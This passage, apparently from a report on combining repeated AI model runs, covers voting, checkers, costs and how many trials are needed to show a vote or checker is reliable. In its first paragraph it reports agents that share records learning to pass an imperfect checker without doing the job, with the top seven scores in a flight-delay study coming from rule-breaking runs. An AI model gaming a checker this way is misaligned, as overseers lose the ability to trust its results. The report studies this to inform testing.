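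Attempts that share records start from different points, so they are not separate runs in the sense used for pass@k. Their joint success rate can't be calculated from p and has to be measured directly. Sharing records may also make an imperfect checker less trustworthy, because an agent that can study why earlier designs failed may find a way to pass the test without doing the job. In the 52-run study of flight delays, keeping the best of three runs gave better programs, but the seven highest scores came from runs that had broken the rules.

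### Costs and testing

Voting over five runs costs five times as much as one run but need not take much longer, because the runs can happen at the same time. Stopping once enough answers agree saves money. In a simulation by Ding, this cut the average number of runs from 50 to about 20 without raising the error rate. Retries take longer because they have to happen one after another. In the mechanical-design study, each attempt could take three hours of working time, so eight attempts with shared records could take a full day.

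Using a better model may cost less than running a weaker one several times. In the study of software failures, a single run of GPT-6.1 Sol found the cause about as often as at least one of three runs of GPT-6 Luna did, and a single run doesn't need a checker to pick the right answer from several.

The runs, the vote, the checker and the rule for calling an engineer together form a new system with its own success probability. The office can calculate that probability from p only if errors are independent and f is known, and both conditions are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a vote of five runs is right more than 99% of the time on one task, the office would need 299 votes without a failure, or 1,495 runs.

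Some combinations can be ruled out sooner. In Chen's results for MATH-500, the 95% interval for the share of problems on which all 67 models fail has a lower bound of 3.0%. Even if the true share is that low, no vote among the models could be right on more than 97.0% of problems, which is below the 97.5% that the earlier worked example required for unchecked use.

Testing the checker gets harder as the model improves. To show with 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than 5% of errors, the office has to test it on 59 wrong answers, and it has to catch them all. A model with p = 0.7 takes about 200 runs to produce that many, and one with p = 0.99 takes about 5,900. Planting errors is quicker, but a checker that catches planted errors may still miss the ones the model makes.
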